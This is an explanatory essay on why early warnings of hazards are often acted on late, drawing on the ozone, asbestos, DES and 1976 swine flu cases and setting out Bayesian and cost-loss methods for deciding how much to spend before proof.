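# Funding and acting on early warnings of risks that have not yet materialised

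## What an early warning is, and where the delay arises

An early warning is a reasoned claim that a specific harm may occur, made by people with relevant knowledge while there is still time to act. Astronomers issue such warnings about asteroids, virologists about influenza strains, aid workers about famine, and AI researchers about the systems they build. In 1974, before anyone had measured a loss of atmospheric ozone, two chemists calculated that a family of common refrigerants could destroy it.

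Governments, companies and foundations often respond to credible warnings only years later, or too weakly. Students of conflict prevention call this delay or shortfall the warning-response gap. It also occurs outside war. In *Twelve late lessons*, the European Environment Agency (2001) compared the histories of asbestos, benzene, "mad cow" disease and other hazards, and found that the gap usually lasted many years or decades, and in some cases more than a century.

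People who write about such threats use several terms loosely. Their strict meanings are these:

| Term | Meaning | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prevention | Spending that makes the harmful event less likely | Pushing an asteroid off a collision course |
| Preparedness | Spending before the event that makes its consequences smaller | Stockpiling antiviral drugs before an influenza pandemic |
| Relief | Spending after the event has begun to do harm | Shipping food to a district where people are already starving |
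| False alarm | A warning that people acted on although the threat was not real or would not have arrived | Evacuating a city for a hurricane that turns out to sea |
| Missed warning | A correct warning that nobody acted on in time | The warnings about asbestos dust from 1898 onwards |
| Lead time | The time an effective measure needs from decision to working capacity | The years between ordering a vaccine factory and the first usable doses |

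A warning counts as early if it leaves enough time to put the measure in place. Two years' notice is ample for a measure that takes one year but too little for one that takes five.

### From warning to protection

Before a warning protects anyone, someone credible has to issue it, an official body has to recognise the problem, and somebody has to set money aside for it. The money then has to produce working capacity, such as a telescope, a vaccine plant or an effective substitute chemical. A delay at any of these four steps can hold up the rest, and a measure that helps at one step may do nothing at another.

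The warning itself may come late because nobody knows of the danger, or because those who know of it are not the ones making the decisions. The European Environment Agency calls the first societal ignorance and the second institutional ignorance. The remedy for societal ignorance is research and long-term monitoring, while institutional ignorance requires better communication because someone already has the facts.

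Recognition fails when officials have the information and discount it. British officials identified bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE, or "mad cow" disease) in 1986, but research into whether cows passed it to their calves started only in 1989, and experiments on whether sheep scrapie could infect cattle started only in 1996. Throughout, the government reassured the public by citing a lack of evidence, though nobody was looking for any. More forecasting would not have helped much, because someone with authority still had to order the obvious experiments.

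Funding is a separate obstacle, because an agency can recognise a problem at almost no cost but has to take money from something else to address it. The preface to the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* notes that the costs of prevention are tangible and come soon, while those of inaction are diffuse and usually come later. Voters' neglect of preparedness makes prevention harder still to fund. In *Warning Without Response*, Monnier, Benett and colleagues describe the same delay among donors to conflict prevention, who ask for more data and certainty while existing crises absorb their attention. They recommend clear thresholds for action and flexible funding over several years.

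Even a well-funded response can arrive late if nobody has built the means to deliver it. Monnier and colleagues note that the gap is sometimes purely logistical, as when it is clear from the data that a conflict is about to break out but no one is in place to respond. The only remedy is to start preparing earlier, beginning with whatever takes longest to put in place.

So a funder needs to know where a particular warning has been delayed. A foundation that pays for better forecasts of a hazard officials already believe in will probably achieve very little.

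### CFCs and the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) came into use after 1928 as refrigerants, and later as propellants in spray cans, blowing agents for foam and solvents for cleaning electronics. They are not flammable or poisonous to people, and they react with almost nothing. In 1974 Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland argued in the journal *Nature* that because CFCs are so stable, they would drift intact into the stratosphere, where intense ultraviolet light would break them apart and release chlorine. Chlorine takes an atom from an ozone molecule without being used up, so a single CFC molecule can destroy thousands of ozone molecules. With less ozone overhead, more ultraviolet light reaches the ground, where it causes skin cancer and cataracts and damages crops.

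Some of the money came before the warning. In 1972 the chemical company DuPont invited other producers to investigate where their gases ended up, and 19 companies formed a panel that eventually put at least $20 million into research. *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018) gives that figure and is the fullest dated account here. It is not a detached account, because Andersen worked on the phase-out at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and a co-author ran the treaty's secretariat, so its chronology is more useful than its praise.

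Official recognition took less than a year. In April 1975 the governing council of the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) backed a programme on risks to the ozone layer, and a World Plan of Action followed in 1976, according to UNEP's *Vienna Convention at 40*. The plan covered monitoring, health effects and ways of estimating costs and benefits, but required no cuts.

Consumers and individual governments made the first cuts. Molina and Rowland had called for a boycott of CFC hairsprays and deodorants, and such sprays accounted for about half of global emissions, weighted by the damage each substance does to ozone. The aerosol industry replied with newspaper ads, and one trade magazine suggested that the two men were Soviet agents. But a few manufacturers advertised CFC-free products, and by the time US regulators banned non-essential aerosol uses in 1978, almost every American company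 had already switched. Canada, Sweden and the Netherlands also passed bans.

Then the response stalled for most of a decade. In 1979 the European Community adopted only a voluntary limit on production, according to the University of Leicester's *Ozone and CFC's*. Other uses of CFCs grew quickly enough to cancel out the reduction in their use in spray cans. UNEP concedes that estimates of the likely depletion "fluctuated widely from year to year", which gave opponents an argument against controls. A UNEP group began drafting a convention in 1981, and 20 nations signed it in Vienna in March 1985. They promised to cooperate on research and to adopt suitable policies. The convention mentioned CFCs only in an annex, in a list of substances thought capable of altering the ozone layer.

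Meanwhile, the ozone over Antarctica had been thinning. Research stations there recorded a drop of about 20% in 1981, but Andersen and colleagues found that none of the scientists published the result or asked another station whether it had seen the same. Japanese researchers reported low readings in 1984 without recognising their significance. The British Antarctic Survey published its findings in May 1985, two months after the Vienna Convention was signed. The warning was therefore delayed by four years, and it came eleven years after the general danger had become public.

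After that, governments acted quickly. In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Commission signed the Montreal Protocol, which originally required a 50% cut from 1986 levels in five major ozone-depleting substances by 1999, according to EARTH Magazine's *Benchmarks*. The parties tightened it repeatedly, and in 1990 they created a Multilateral Fund to cover developing countries' extra costs. The United States and Europe ended CFC production in 1996 and the rest of the world did so in 2010. By 2017 the parties had phased out 99% of the controlled substances.

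From 1974, it took about one year to reach official recognition, four to reach the first national bans, thirteen to reach binding international limits, sixteen to set up a dedicated international fund and thirty-six to end CFC production. The atmosphere recovers even more slowly, because CFC-12, one of the main compounds, has an atmospheric lifetime of about 140 years. In *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) expects ozone to return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world and around 2066 over the Antarctic, if current policies hold. These dates come from the 2022 scientific assessment and assume that countries comply, but Chipperfield describes rising emissions of the banned CFC-11, some of them from eastern China. The trend is still in the right direction. The 2025 ozone hole's deficit peaked at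 36.7 million tons of ozone, compared with an average of 50.1 million for 1990–2010 (WMO, 2026).

This was quick compared with asbestos, for fairly specific reasons. Almost all the countries that made CFCs signed at the start, and trade restrictions put pressure on those that stayed out. Replacement was affordable. In 1987 a team of experts convened by the EPA estimated that new chemicals would cost three to five times as much as CFCs, which then sold for under $2 a kilogram, and that recovering and recycling the old ones would be cheaper still. Negotiators had been working since 1981, so they had a draft framework when the Antarctic news broke. Carmakers also shortened the lead time. They jointly announced that they would adopt a substitute refrigerant before it had regulatory approval or a commercial supply, so chemical companies could invest knowing that they had buyers.

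People still disagree about whether it was a success of early warning. IGSD, the institute that Andersen joined after the EPA, published *The Precautionary Principle and the Environment*, whose subtitle describes an "immediate global response" to Molina and Rowland. The European Environment Agency includes the same case among its late lessons. Joe Farman, who led the British Antarctic work, wrote in *Halocarbons and Stratospheric Ozone* that the world had escaped "by good fortune rather than good judgement".

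Farman's view fits the dates better. During eleven years of warnings based on calculation, a handful of countries banned spray cans and governments agreed a convention without limits. Governments agreed to binding cuts twenty-eight months after scientists published a measured loss. Without the earlier work, that would surely have taken longer, and governments did sign before anyone had shown harm to human health. But the case gives less support than its reputation suggests to the idea that governments will pay for protection based on a forecast alone.

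### Why good warnings fail

The most pessimistic answer comes from the study of surprise attack. Betts (1978), in *Analysis, War, and Decision*, argued that no reorganisation of intelligence agencies can prevent strategic failures. The evidence before an attack is ambiguous, judgement is ambivalent, and the reforms that follow each failure erode over time. Analysts often find the relevant data, and the larger problem is that leaders dismiss correct estimates, which makes it hard to separate intelligence failures from policy failures. Betts concluded that the usual remedies, including devil's advocates and routine worst-case analysis, either demand time that leaders do not have or create new problems while solving old ones.

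Israel faced one such problem in 1973. Its military command thought an attack more likely in May, when none came, than in October, when Egypt and Syria attacked. The chief of staff, David Elazar, lost credibility with intelligence officers because of the mistake in May, and Betts reports that Elazar could not persuade his colleagues in October, when he was right. An agency that lowers its warning threshold to miss fewer threats will raise more false alarms, and each false alarm makes the next correct warning harder to believe.

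It is unclear how far Betts's argument applies to other hazards. An army planning a surprise attack hides its preparations and may leave its target only days to react, whereas the threat from CFCs was not concealed and the world had years to respond. Where the argument does apply, better warning systems cannot eliminate the delay between warning and action by themselves, and some money should go to preparations that work even when leaders disbelieve the warning.

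Meyer, De Franco and Otto (2020), in *Warning about war*, are less fatalistic. They looked at how warnings fared in the United States, Britain, Germany and three international organisations before the violence in Rwanda (1994), Darfur (2003), Georgia (2008) and Ukraine (2014). They treat a warning as an attempt to persuade somebody, which can be done well or badly, whereas earlier writers tended to blame leaders for lacking receptivity or political will. In the chapter *A Theory of Conflict Warning as Persuasion in Foreign Policy* (2019), they distinguish claims about knowledge (what may happen), relevance (why it matters to the recipient) and action (what to do about it), which a warning may contain in any mixture. Officials' trust in a warning also depends on whether it comes from inside the government, as from a diplomat or intelligence analyst, or from outside it, as from a journalist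 or charity.

The ozone case fits this scheme quite well. Molina and Rowland offered a chemical mechanism, an estimate that a 10% loss of ozone could mean up to 80,000 extra skin cancers a year in the United States, and a demand to ban certain sprays. The Japanese report of 1984 was the better measurement, but it contained little besides knowledge and had almost no effect.

Meyer and his co-authors also object to judging a warning only by whether preventive action followed. An official may accept that a war is likely and still decide, for defensible reasons, that no available measure would stop it. Reformers who mistake that decision for a failure to listen will try to fix the wrong stage of the process between warning and action.

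### The trouble with hindsight

Most beliefs about ignored warnings come from looking back at disasters. After a disaster, investigators can easily find the correct warnings because they know what to search for, and nobody looks for the wrong ones. King's College London's *When and why are warnings about violent conflict heeded?* (2019) recounts that Meyer began his research with this suspicion, wondering whether the literature exaggerated the quality of the warnings and underestimated how hard it was for decision-makers to know whom to believe.

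A hypothetical example shows the size of the distortion. Suppose an agency receives 200 warnings over twenty years, of which 10 are correct, and ignores them all. An inquiry into each of the ten disasters will find a correct warning in the files, and the public will rightly conclude that the agency had notice every time. But for the official who read the warnings as they came in, 19 out of 20 were wrong. The official may still have been wrong to ignore them, since ten disasters may well cost more than 190 wasted precautions. Even so, we cannot tell from the inquiries how much such a warning was worth when it arrived.

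Betts repeats a story about the opposite error. A British Foreign Office researcher, who had supposedly served from 1903 to 1950, boasted that worried colleagues had predicted war every year and that he had denied it each time and was "only wrong twice". He had been right in nearly every year but had missed both world wars.

Successful warnings are missing from the record too. Grabo, in *Warning Intelligence*, a monograph on how agencies detect coming attacks, observes that "a non-event attracts no attention" and that one can rarely prove a forecast averted a disaster. If an attacker calls off an attack because the other side has mobilised, the prediction looks false. Collections of case studies inherit these biases. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) acknowledges that in most of its cases, and most of those in the 2001 volume, there was a warning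 but nobody took preventive action. To fill that gap, the 2013 volume also looks for false alarms, and concludes that they are rare compared with missed warnings.

A fairer test would start with warnings recorded when people made them and follow all of them, whether or not harm came, but few studies do this. Without such a record, the best safeguard against hindsight is to ask what a competent official could have known at the time. In 1980, an official could have known that there was a plausible mechanism for ozone loss and that the estimates kept changing, but no one had measured a hole. Even the scientists most active on the issue had not predicted that the damage would appear first over Antarctica.

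## Judging whether a warning deserves action

Officials can usually judge how strong the case for a new warning is, even though they cannot know whether it will prove right. Five questions cover most of this assessment. Someone outside the warner's circle should write dated answers to them, so that others can later check the judgement against what was known at the time.

1. Who issued the warning, and what do they stand to gain or lose by it? The same applies to the people who deny it.
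2. What is the mechanism, step by step, from cause to harm?
3. What does the warner predict that people who disagree do not?
4. What do independent experts say, and forecasters with a good record?
5. What observation would show the warning to be wrong, and how soon could anyone make it?

If someone making a claim has an interest in it, that is a reason to look for a person who has the skill to check it and nothing to gain, though the interest does not make the claim false. Turner Brothers, a British asbestos firm, carried out three investigations of cancer deaths around its Rochdale factory and found no excess lung cancer, though its doctor admitted that he knew no statistics. In 1953 the firm brought in an outside epidemiologist, Richard Doll. He found that workers with 20 or more years' exposure had ten times the expected risk, and the directors tried to stop him publishing. The European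 Environment Agency's 2001 volume, which describes this case, also reports that insurers in the United States and Canada were already refusing to cover asbestos workers by 1918. The insurers gave up premiums by refusing, so their judgement was more informative than an opinion from someone with no money at stake.

When a warning states a mechanism, other people can test it, but the mechanism may not apply to the case at hand. In 1977 the United States required a cancer warning on the sweetener saccharin because it gave rats bladder cancer. Scientists now generally agree that saccharin does not cause bladder cancer in humans, as Hansen and Tickner explain in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the European Environment Agency's 2013 volume.

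The third question is what evidence could show which side is right. In 1906 a London doctor, Montague Murray, told a government inquiry about a patient who had worked in the dustiest room of an asbestos factory. The man said that his nine workmates there had all died at around the age of thirty. If dust was the cause, the deaths should have been concentrated among people with long exposure, and the inquiry could have checked this by investigating the factory. It did not, and it left asbestos-related disease off the list of industrial diseases. In a study published in 1930, two government inspectors examined 363 asbestos workers and found lung scarring in 66% of those with 20 or more years in the job and in none of those with less than four.

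The fifth question matters most for slow hazards. Asbestos diseases appear 10 to 40 years after exposure, so for decades the industry could argue, without anyone being able to refute it, that dust levels had fallen and current conditions were probably safe. When harm takes that long to appear, its absence so far is very weak evidence of safety. It also helps to settle in advance what would count as proof. In 1975 DuPont promised in a newspaper advertisement to stop making the offending CFCs if "reputable evidence" showed that they were a health hazard through ozone loss. It did not define the phrase, and until 1986 it denied that such evidence existed.

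### The questions applied to swine flu in 1976

In late January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of influenza, and one died after a forced march. The virus resembled the one that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918–19. In March, President Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole population.

Few people suspected the scientists of self-interest, though some critics in Congress foresaw huge profits for vaccine makers. The warning was weaker on mechanism, because although a new strain had spread among soldiers, the forecast that it would return as a pandemic relied largely on patterns in past outbreaks. Epidemics in 1946, 1957 and 1968 suggested an eleven-year cycle, another theory held that virulent strains returned after sixty or seventy years, and no new strain had ever appeared without causing a major epidemic. These patterns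 came from a handful of cases, and it was partly luck that they all pointed to the same year.

Expert support for the programme looked stronger than it was. The specialists Ford consulted voted unanimously for it, but many felt that the meeting was a formality and that he had already decided. Some evidence also weakened the case for the programme. English researchers gave the virus to six volunteers, and only four developed even minor symptoms. A study in monkeys suggested that it would cause only mild disease.

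The warning could be shown to be wrong only if the virus stayed away during the next flu season. One member of the government's vaccine committee proposed making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer signal. According to some accounts, the director of the Center for Disease Control and a few colleagues discussed this during a break and rejected it because distribution would take too long. Their concern was reasonable, since in 1957 only about a quarter of the doses had been given before the massive outbreaks began.

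About 40 million Americans received the vaccine. The pandemic never came, and in December officials suspended the programme after reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare neurological disease, in 107 people, six of whom died. Hansen and Tickner count this as a genuine false alarm, but they doubt that the decision was wrong given what was known and what was at stake. That seems fair for the decision to make the vaccine, but the decision to inject it is harder to defend. If officials had applied the five questions in March, they would not have had grounds to dismiss the warning, but they would have seen how much depended on whether the virus was still spreading. They could have kept checking this while the vaccine was being made.

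### Clarke and Eddy's criteria

The best-known attempt at a fuller checklist is in *Warnings*, a 2017 book by Richard Clarke and R.P. Eddy, two former US security officials. They call a person whose correct warning is ignored a "Cassandra", after the Trojan princess who foresaw her city's fall but persuaded nobody. Clarke told Big Think that their criteria fall under four headings, which are the warner, the decision-maker, the issue and the critics. Users rate a warning under each heading to get what the book calls a Cassandra Coefficient.

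Some of the criteria bear on whether a warning is true, such as whether the warner has proven technical expertise and relies on data. Many of the others only explain why people might ignore the warning, such as that the event has never happened before, that nobody is clearly responsible for it, or that the warner has an off-putting personality. These can be just as true when the warner is wrong.

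Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2018), written by a blogger who picks stocks for a living, is the most useful test of the criteria, though it is one reader's scoring. The blogger applied 24 of the criteria to the early warnings about Bernard Madoff, whose investment fund was a fraud. Ten supported the warning, eight clearly did not, and six were unclear. Overall, the warner rated high, the decision-makers moderate, and both the warning and its critics low, so the method would have given a correct warning fairly low priority. The blogger expected Clarke and Eddy to disagree with some of these ratings, and it is a problem for the method if careful readers can get different answers. The blogger also considered warnings about al-Qaeda in the late 1990s and about "dihydrogen monoxide", a spoof chemical scare about water, and reached a "maybe" for both.

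The more basic objection is that Clarke and Eddy chose their cases after the fact. *Warnings* (2017), a review in the book-trade newsletter Shelf Awareness, describes seven case studies of disasters that somebody had accurately foreseen, and another Big Think piece says the two men built their system by searching history for past Cassandras. Such a search can show what correct warnings have in common, but not whether wrong warnings share it. Their book discusses some failed warnings only briefly, including the "population bomb" famines that forecasters expected from the 1970s. Bayesian Investor makes the same point about the analyst who foresaw Citigroup's near-collapse in 2008. Thousands of similarly competent people warn about particular companies, and their right and wrong warnings look much alike.

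So the evidence does not support Clarke's claim in *Cultivating Cassandras* that the experts whom governments ignore today are "very likely to be right". It is easier to accept his proposal for a small group of officials from every cabinet agency to look for neglected warnings and share what they find, because the group needs only to give those warnings a hearing. Even the sceptical blogger thought such an office would be cheap enough to try.

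### What a warning does to the probability

To judge a warning, we need to know how often such warnings come when nothing is wrong. Suppose that 2% of suspected hazards of some kind are real. A panel of experts reviews them and issues warnings for 80% of the real ones and 10% of the rest. These figures are invented, but the same calculation works for any others.

Out of 1,000 suspected hazards, 20 are real and the panel warns about 16 of them. The other 980 are not real, but the panel warns about 98 of those as well. That makes 114 warnings, of which 16 are correct. In symbols,

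P(real | warning) = (0.02 × 0.80) / (0.02 × 0.80 + 0.98 × 0.10) = 0.016 / 0.114 ≈ 14%.

Most people guess a much higher figure, because they notice that the panel is right about 80% of real hazards and forget how many unreal ones it has to consider. Changing one assumption at a time shows which of them matter:

| Change | Probability that the hazard is real after a warning |
| --- | --- |
| None | 14% |
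| The panel catches 95% of real hazards, not 80% | 16% |
| It warns about 5% of unreal hazards, not 10% | 25% |
| The starting probability is 10%, not 2% | 47% |
| A second, independent panel with the same error rates also warns | 57% |

For hazards as rare as these, a panel gains more credibility by raising fewer false alarms than by catching a few more real threats. A second panel's opinion also helps a great deal, but only if it is independent. If both panels rely on the same data and theory, as the influenza experts largely did in 1976, the second warning adds very little.

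A warning with a 14% chance of being right is probably wrong, but that is not a sufficient reason to dismiss it. The hazard is seven times as likely to be real as it was before the warning, and about thirty times as likely as one that the panel has reviewed and passed, for which the chance is under half a percent. If a precaution costs $1 million and prevents $100 million of damage when the hazard is real, acting on all 114 warnings would cost $114 million and prevent $1.6 billion of damage, even though 98 of the precautions would be unnecessary. A more expensive or less effective precaution might not be worth taking at the same probability, so it needs its own calculation. Even if the precaution is not worth taking, the warning may justify paying for an experiment that would change the estimate.

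### How often warnings turn out to be wrong

Nobody has measured these error rates for warnings in general. The largest collection of cases, the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, cannot be used to estimate them because of how its editors chose the cases. For the 2001 volume, they picked fourteen well-known hazards that were understood well enough to judge how governments had dealt with them, and all fourteen turned out to be harmful. The editors also disclosed that most of the authors had taken part in the events they described. Farman, who wrote about ozone, is one example.

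The collection is better evidence of how long governments can take to act on a correct warning. A British factory inspector, Lucy Deane, reported the harmful effects of asbestos dust in 1898, and a French inspector reported some 50 deaths among women in asbestos textile work in 1906. Britain introduced dust controls in 1931 but had prosecuted only two firms under them by 1968. By 1960 doctors in South Africa had linked asbestos to mesothelioma, a cancer that usually kills within a year. Britain did not decide on a full ban until 1998. A Dutch estimate suggests that if the Netherlands had banned asbestos in 1965 instead of 1993, it would have had some 34,000 fewer victims and avoided some 41 billion guilders in building and compensation costs.

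The other case is diethylstilboestrol (DES), a synthetic hormone. Reports that it caused cancer in laboratory animals appeared from 1938, the year chemists first made it. From 1947 American doctors prescribed it to pregnant women in the mistaken belief that it prevented miscarriage. In 1971 researchers studied eight young women with a rare vaginal cancer and found that the mothers of seven had taken DES while pregnant, compared with none of the mothers of 32 women without the disease. The US Food and Drug Administration withdrew its approval for use in pregnancy seven months later, but doctors in some other countries kept prescribing it. Cancer in animals was a correct warning for DES but a false one for saccharin, and an official with only the animal results could hardly have told which was which.

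The editors of the 2001 volume looked for false alarms. They asked industry representatives for examples, and some pointed them to an American publication that listed about 25. The editors invited them to submit the best half dozen, but no case was strong enough to include. Hansen and Tickner continued the search for the 2013 volume, building on *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007).

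They searched the literature and interviewed experts from industry, universities, campaign groups and think tanks, and collected 88 cases that somebody had called over-regulation. Most came from a few books by critics of regulation. To count as a false alarm, a case had to meet two conditions. A regulator had taken a mandatory measure against the suspected risk, and later evidence gave "high confidence", meaning at least 67%, that the risk was not there. To decide, they consulted reviews by international bodies first, then national ones, and individual studies only where there were no reviews. Their list breaks down like this:

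| Verdict | Cases | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence is unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones and brain tumours |
| Regulators never acted | 11 | Coffee and pancreatic cancer |
| The critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| The precaution involved a risk of its own | 6 | Removing nitrites from cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu, 1976 |

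The other three false alarms were saccharin, the slow approval of food irradiation, and a 1971 decision to plant extra maize because of a crop disease that did much less damage than expected. Hansen and Tickner conclude from this that the fear of false alarms is misplaced.

Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, replied that their criteria label many highly uncertain risks as real even where nobody has demonstrated harm. In his view, they treated deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values and disputed statistical associations as proven causes. Such a method would find few false alarms even if there were many. The Scientific Alliance, a group based in Cambridge, objected in a commentary on Cambridge Network that "high confidence" is the authors' subjective judgement and that the definition excludes any scare that did not lead to regulation. It also called the 2013 volume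 political. The commentary wrongly claims that the review left open whether the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine causes autism. Hansen and Tickner report that large studies found no link, and they list the case as an alarm on which regulators never acted.

They concede that other researchers might sort the cases differently, and say they set out their categories so that anyone can repeat the exercise. Because there are so many cases, they remain confident that genuine false alarms are few. They add that some companies have recruited experts to dispute risks and allege over-regulation, which would help to explain why so many of the allegations fail. The European Environment Agency's own defence of precaution, *More or less precaution?*, also blames opposition on vested interests and on scientists who wait for very strong evidence. That may explain some of the criticism, but it does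 not answer Cox's complaint about the criteria.

The review shows that people allege over-regulation too easily, but not that warnings are rarely wrong. The 32 unsettled cases outnumber the false alarms by eight to one, so the number of false alarms could rise considerably as evidence comes in. The unsettled cases even include BSE and its human form, which the same agency's 2001 volume presents as a missed warning. The calculation with the panel also has to count wrong warnings that no regulator acted on, such as the one over the MMR vaccine, which the review's definition of a false alarm excludes.

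Hansen and Tickner also suggest that false alarms are scarce because agencies demand strong evidence before they act. If they are right, acting on weaker evidence could make false alarms more common.

### Asking experts and forecasters for numbers

Without measured error rates, someone has to estimate the probabilities, and expert elicitation is a structured way of asking specialists to do so. An organiser asks each specialist a precisely worded question separately, collects their reasons, shows the group how much their estimates differ, and then asks again. Some organisers also ask questions whose answers they already know, and give more weight to the specialists who do well on those.

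Asking each expert for a probability is mainly useful because it reveals disagreement. Ford's advisers voted unanimously in 1976, but a scientist who put the chance of a pandemic at 5% and one who put it at 50% could both have voted yes. If Ford had seen numbers that far apart, he would have had good reason to ask about stockpiling. However, specialists in a hazard tend to share training, data and sometimes funding, so ten similar answers may amount to only two or three independent ones.

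Forecasting tournaments can identify outsiders to help judge a warning. Many people answer the same questions, each with a deadline, and the organisers score them once the answers are known. They usually use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), so lower scores are better. The psychologist Philip Tetlock helped to lead a team in a tournament that a US intelligence research agency began in 2011. Bayesian Investor recommends him over advice specific to Cassandras. Some volunteers stayed well ahead of the rest from one year to the next. If such people find a warning plausible after reading the evidence, it has passed a test independent of its author.

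Forecasters in tournaments have earned their record mostly on questions that resolve within a year or so and are not about rare events. A similar record is hard to build for the hazards discussed here. Suppose a disaster has a 2% chance of happening each year, and one forecaster correctly says 2% every year while another says 0.2%. In a year without the disaster, the first has a squared error of 0.0004 and the second 0.000004, so the worse forecaster gets the better score. There is an 82% chance that ten years pass without the disaster, and the forecaster who dangerously underestimated the risk would then have the better score for the whole decade.

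Pooling many unrelated hazards helps to test forecasters who disagree about small probabilities. A hundred hazards should produce about two disasters a year if a forecaster who gives each a 2% annual chance is right, and usually none if one who gives a much lower chance is right. But this tests how well a person estimates small probabilities in general, not how well they judge a particular virus or chemical. For the largest hazards, there may be no outcomes to check forecasts against before a decision is needed. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median specialist put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median forecaster with a strong record put it at 1%. The two groups had months to exchange arguments but did not converge.

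Forecasting questions are more practical when they concern events that would come before the predicted harm and on which the warner and the critics disagree. People have begun to ask such questions about AI progress. In the spring of 1976, an organiser could have asked whether any laboratory would find the Fort Dix virus in another community by August. A scientist who expected a pandemic should have given that a fairly high probability, and everyone would have known the answer before the first vaccinations in October. If both sides expect the same events over the next ten years, forecasters cannot settle the argument, and a funder has to decide based on the strength of the proposed mechanism and the consequences of being wrong.

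## Deciding how much to spend before there is proof

A 14% chance that a hazard is real, as in the expert panel example, justifies some precautions but not others. To tell which are justified, weather forecasters compare the average cost of acting with the average cost of doing nothing.

Let C be the cost of a protective measure, L the loss it would avert and p the probability of the harmful event. Someone who takes the measure pays C whatever happens. Someone who does not take it loses L if the event comes and nothing if it stays away, which averages out at p × L. Acting is therefore cheaper on average when C is less than p × L, or

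p > C/L.

Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The boy who cried wolf*, apply the cost-loss rule to the fable. The villagers lose C, the work they could have been doing, whenever they run up the hill, and L if they stay at home when the wolf comes. They should run whenever the chance of a wolf is above C/L. If L is 20 times C, that threshold is 5%, and most of the alarms they respond to may be false. Roulston and Smith suggest that the boy's mistake may have been to overestimate how rational the villagers were.

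Here is the rule applied to two measures at a probability of 14%:

| Cost | Loss averted if the hazard is real | Threshold (C/L) | Average loss averted at 14% | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $50 million | $400 million | 12.5% | $56 million | Act |
| $50 million | $300 million | 16.7% | $42 million | Do not act |

L is the loss the measure would prevent, which is usually less than the total damage. If a sea wall would prevent half the damage from a $600 million flood, L is $300 million.

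A funder can decide how much to spend by applying the same rule to each additional million. At 14%, an extra $1 million is worth spending if it averts at least $7.1 million of loss (1 ÷ 0.14). Suppose the first $20 million of the measure that passed would avert $250 million of loss, and the other $30 million would avert a further $150 million. The first part is worth $35 million on average, but the second is worth only $21 million, which is less than the $30 million it costs. The funder should therefore spend only $20 million, even though the full $50 million package also passes.

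The rule assumes that a false alarm costs only C. It does more harm if people stop responding after too many false alarms, as Israel's chief of staff found in 1973. Roulston and Smith modelled the case where compliance depends on how readily forecasters warn, and found that the best threshold can be higher than C/L. An agency that orders evacuations should probably allow for this, but a foundation that quietly pays for vaccine research has less reason to.

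Losses may also come decades after the spending, and economists usually discount later losses, meaning they give them less weight. At a rate of r a year, they divide a loss t years away by (1 + r)^t. The measure that averts $400 million passes only narrowly, and would fail at a rate of 2% if the loss were six years away, or at 5% if it were three years away. Economists disagree about the right rate. The economist William Nordhaus criticised the Stern Review, a British government report on climate change, for using a rate well below the market return on capital. *Discounting Nordhaus* replies that choosing the rate his way amounts to giving society the preferences of people who own capital. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, regard the rate as a choice for policymakers, with no single correct value. A funder should therefore do the calculation at both a low rate and a high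 one, and disclose whether the answer changes.

### Paying for more evidence first

The measure that averts $300 million fails at 14%, but the funder need not drop it. Suppose a $5 million study would settle whether the hazard is real. There is an 86% chance that the study finds nothing and the funder stops there, and a 14% chance that it confirms the hazard and the funder pays $50 million to avert $300 million. If waiting costs nothing, this plan is worth on average

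0.14 × (300 − 50) − 5 = $30 million.

Doing nothing is worth zero, and taking the measure at once loses $8 million on average. But if the measure would avert only $100 million by the time the study is finished, the plan is worth much less:

0.14 × (100 − 50) − 5 = $2 million.

If the late measure would avert less than about $86 million, the study is not worth buying at all.

Few studies are conclusive, and whether an imperfect one is worth funding can depend on how much delay costs. If this study would confirm 90% of real hazards but also 10% of unreal ones, it would still be worth about $22 million when waiting costs nothing. With the costly delay, it would lose $3 million.

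Even when a measure passes the cost-loss test, it may be worth studying the hazard first. Taking the $400 million measure at once gains $6 million on average, whereas studying the hazard first gains $44 million if waiting costs nothing. Acting at once is better only if the delay would cut the averted loss below about $129 million.

So before paying for research, a funder needs to know how long the study will take, how long the measure will take and how soon the harm could begin. If the study takes two years, the measure five, and the harm could begin in six, waiting for the study leaves people unprotected for a year. The funder can often avoid this by splitting the measure. Suppose that its slowest part costs $10 million of the $50 million, and that starting this part during the study preserves the full $300 million of benefit. The funder pays the other $40 million only if the study confirms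 the hazard:

0.14 × (300 − 40) − 10 − 5 = $21.4 million.

That is more than ten times the value of waiting for the study, although the $10 million has an 86% chance of being wasted. The 1976 proposal to make and stockpile swine flu vaccine followed the same logic.

This method doesn't help when a study can't produce results in time. Asbestos diseases appear so long after exposure that a study based on counting cases could not have protected the workers in it. Research also has no value for the decision if the funder would do the same thing whatever the results, so it helps to ask beforehand which results would change the plan.

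### Keeping a choice open

The $10 million in the last example lets the funder decide later without losing the benefit of an early start. Economists call the value of being able to wait in this way "option value". Arrow and Fisher, and separately Henry, introduced the idea in 1974 for decisions such as whether to develop a wilderness that nobody could later restore. The OECD uses the narrower term "quasi-option value" for the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

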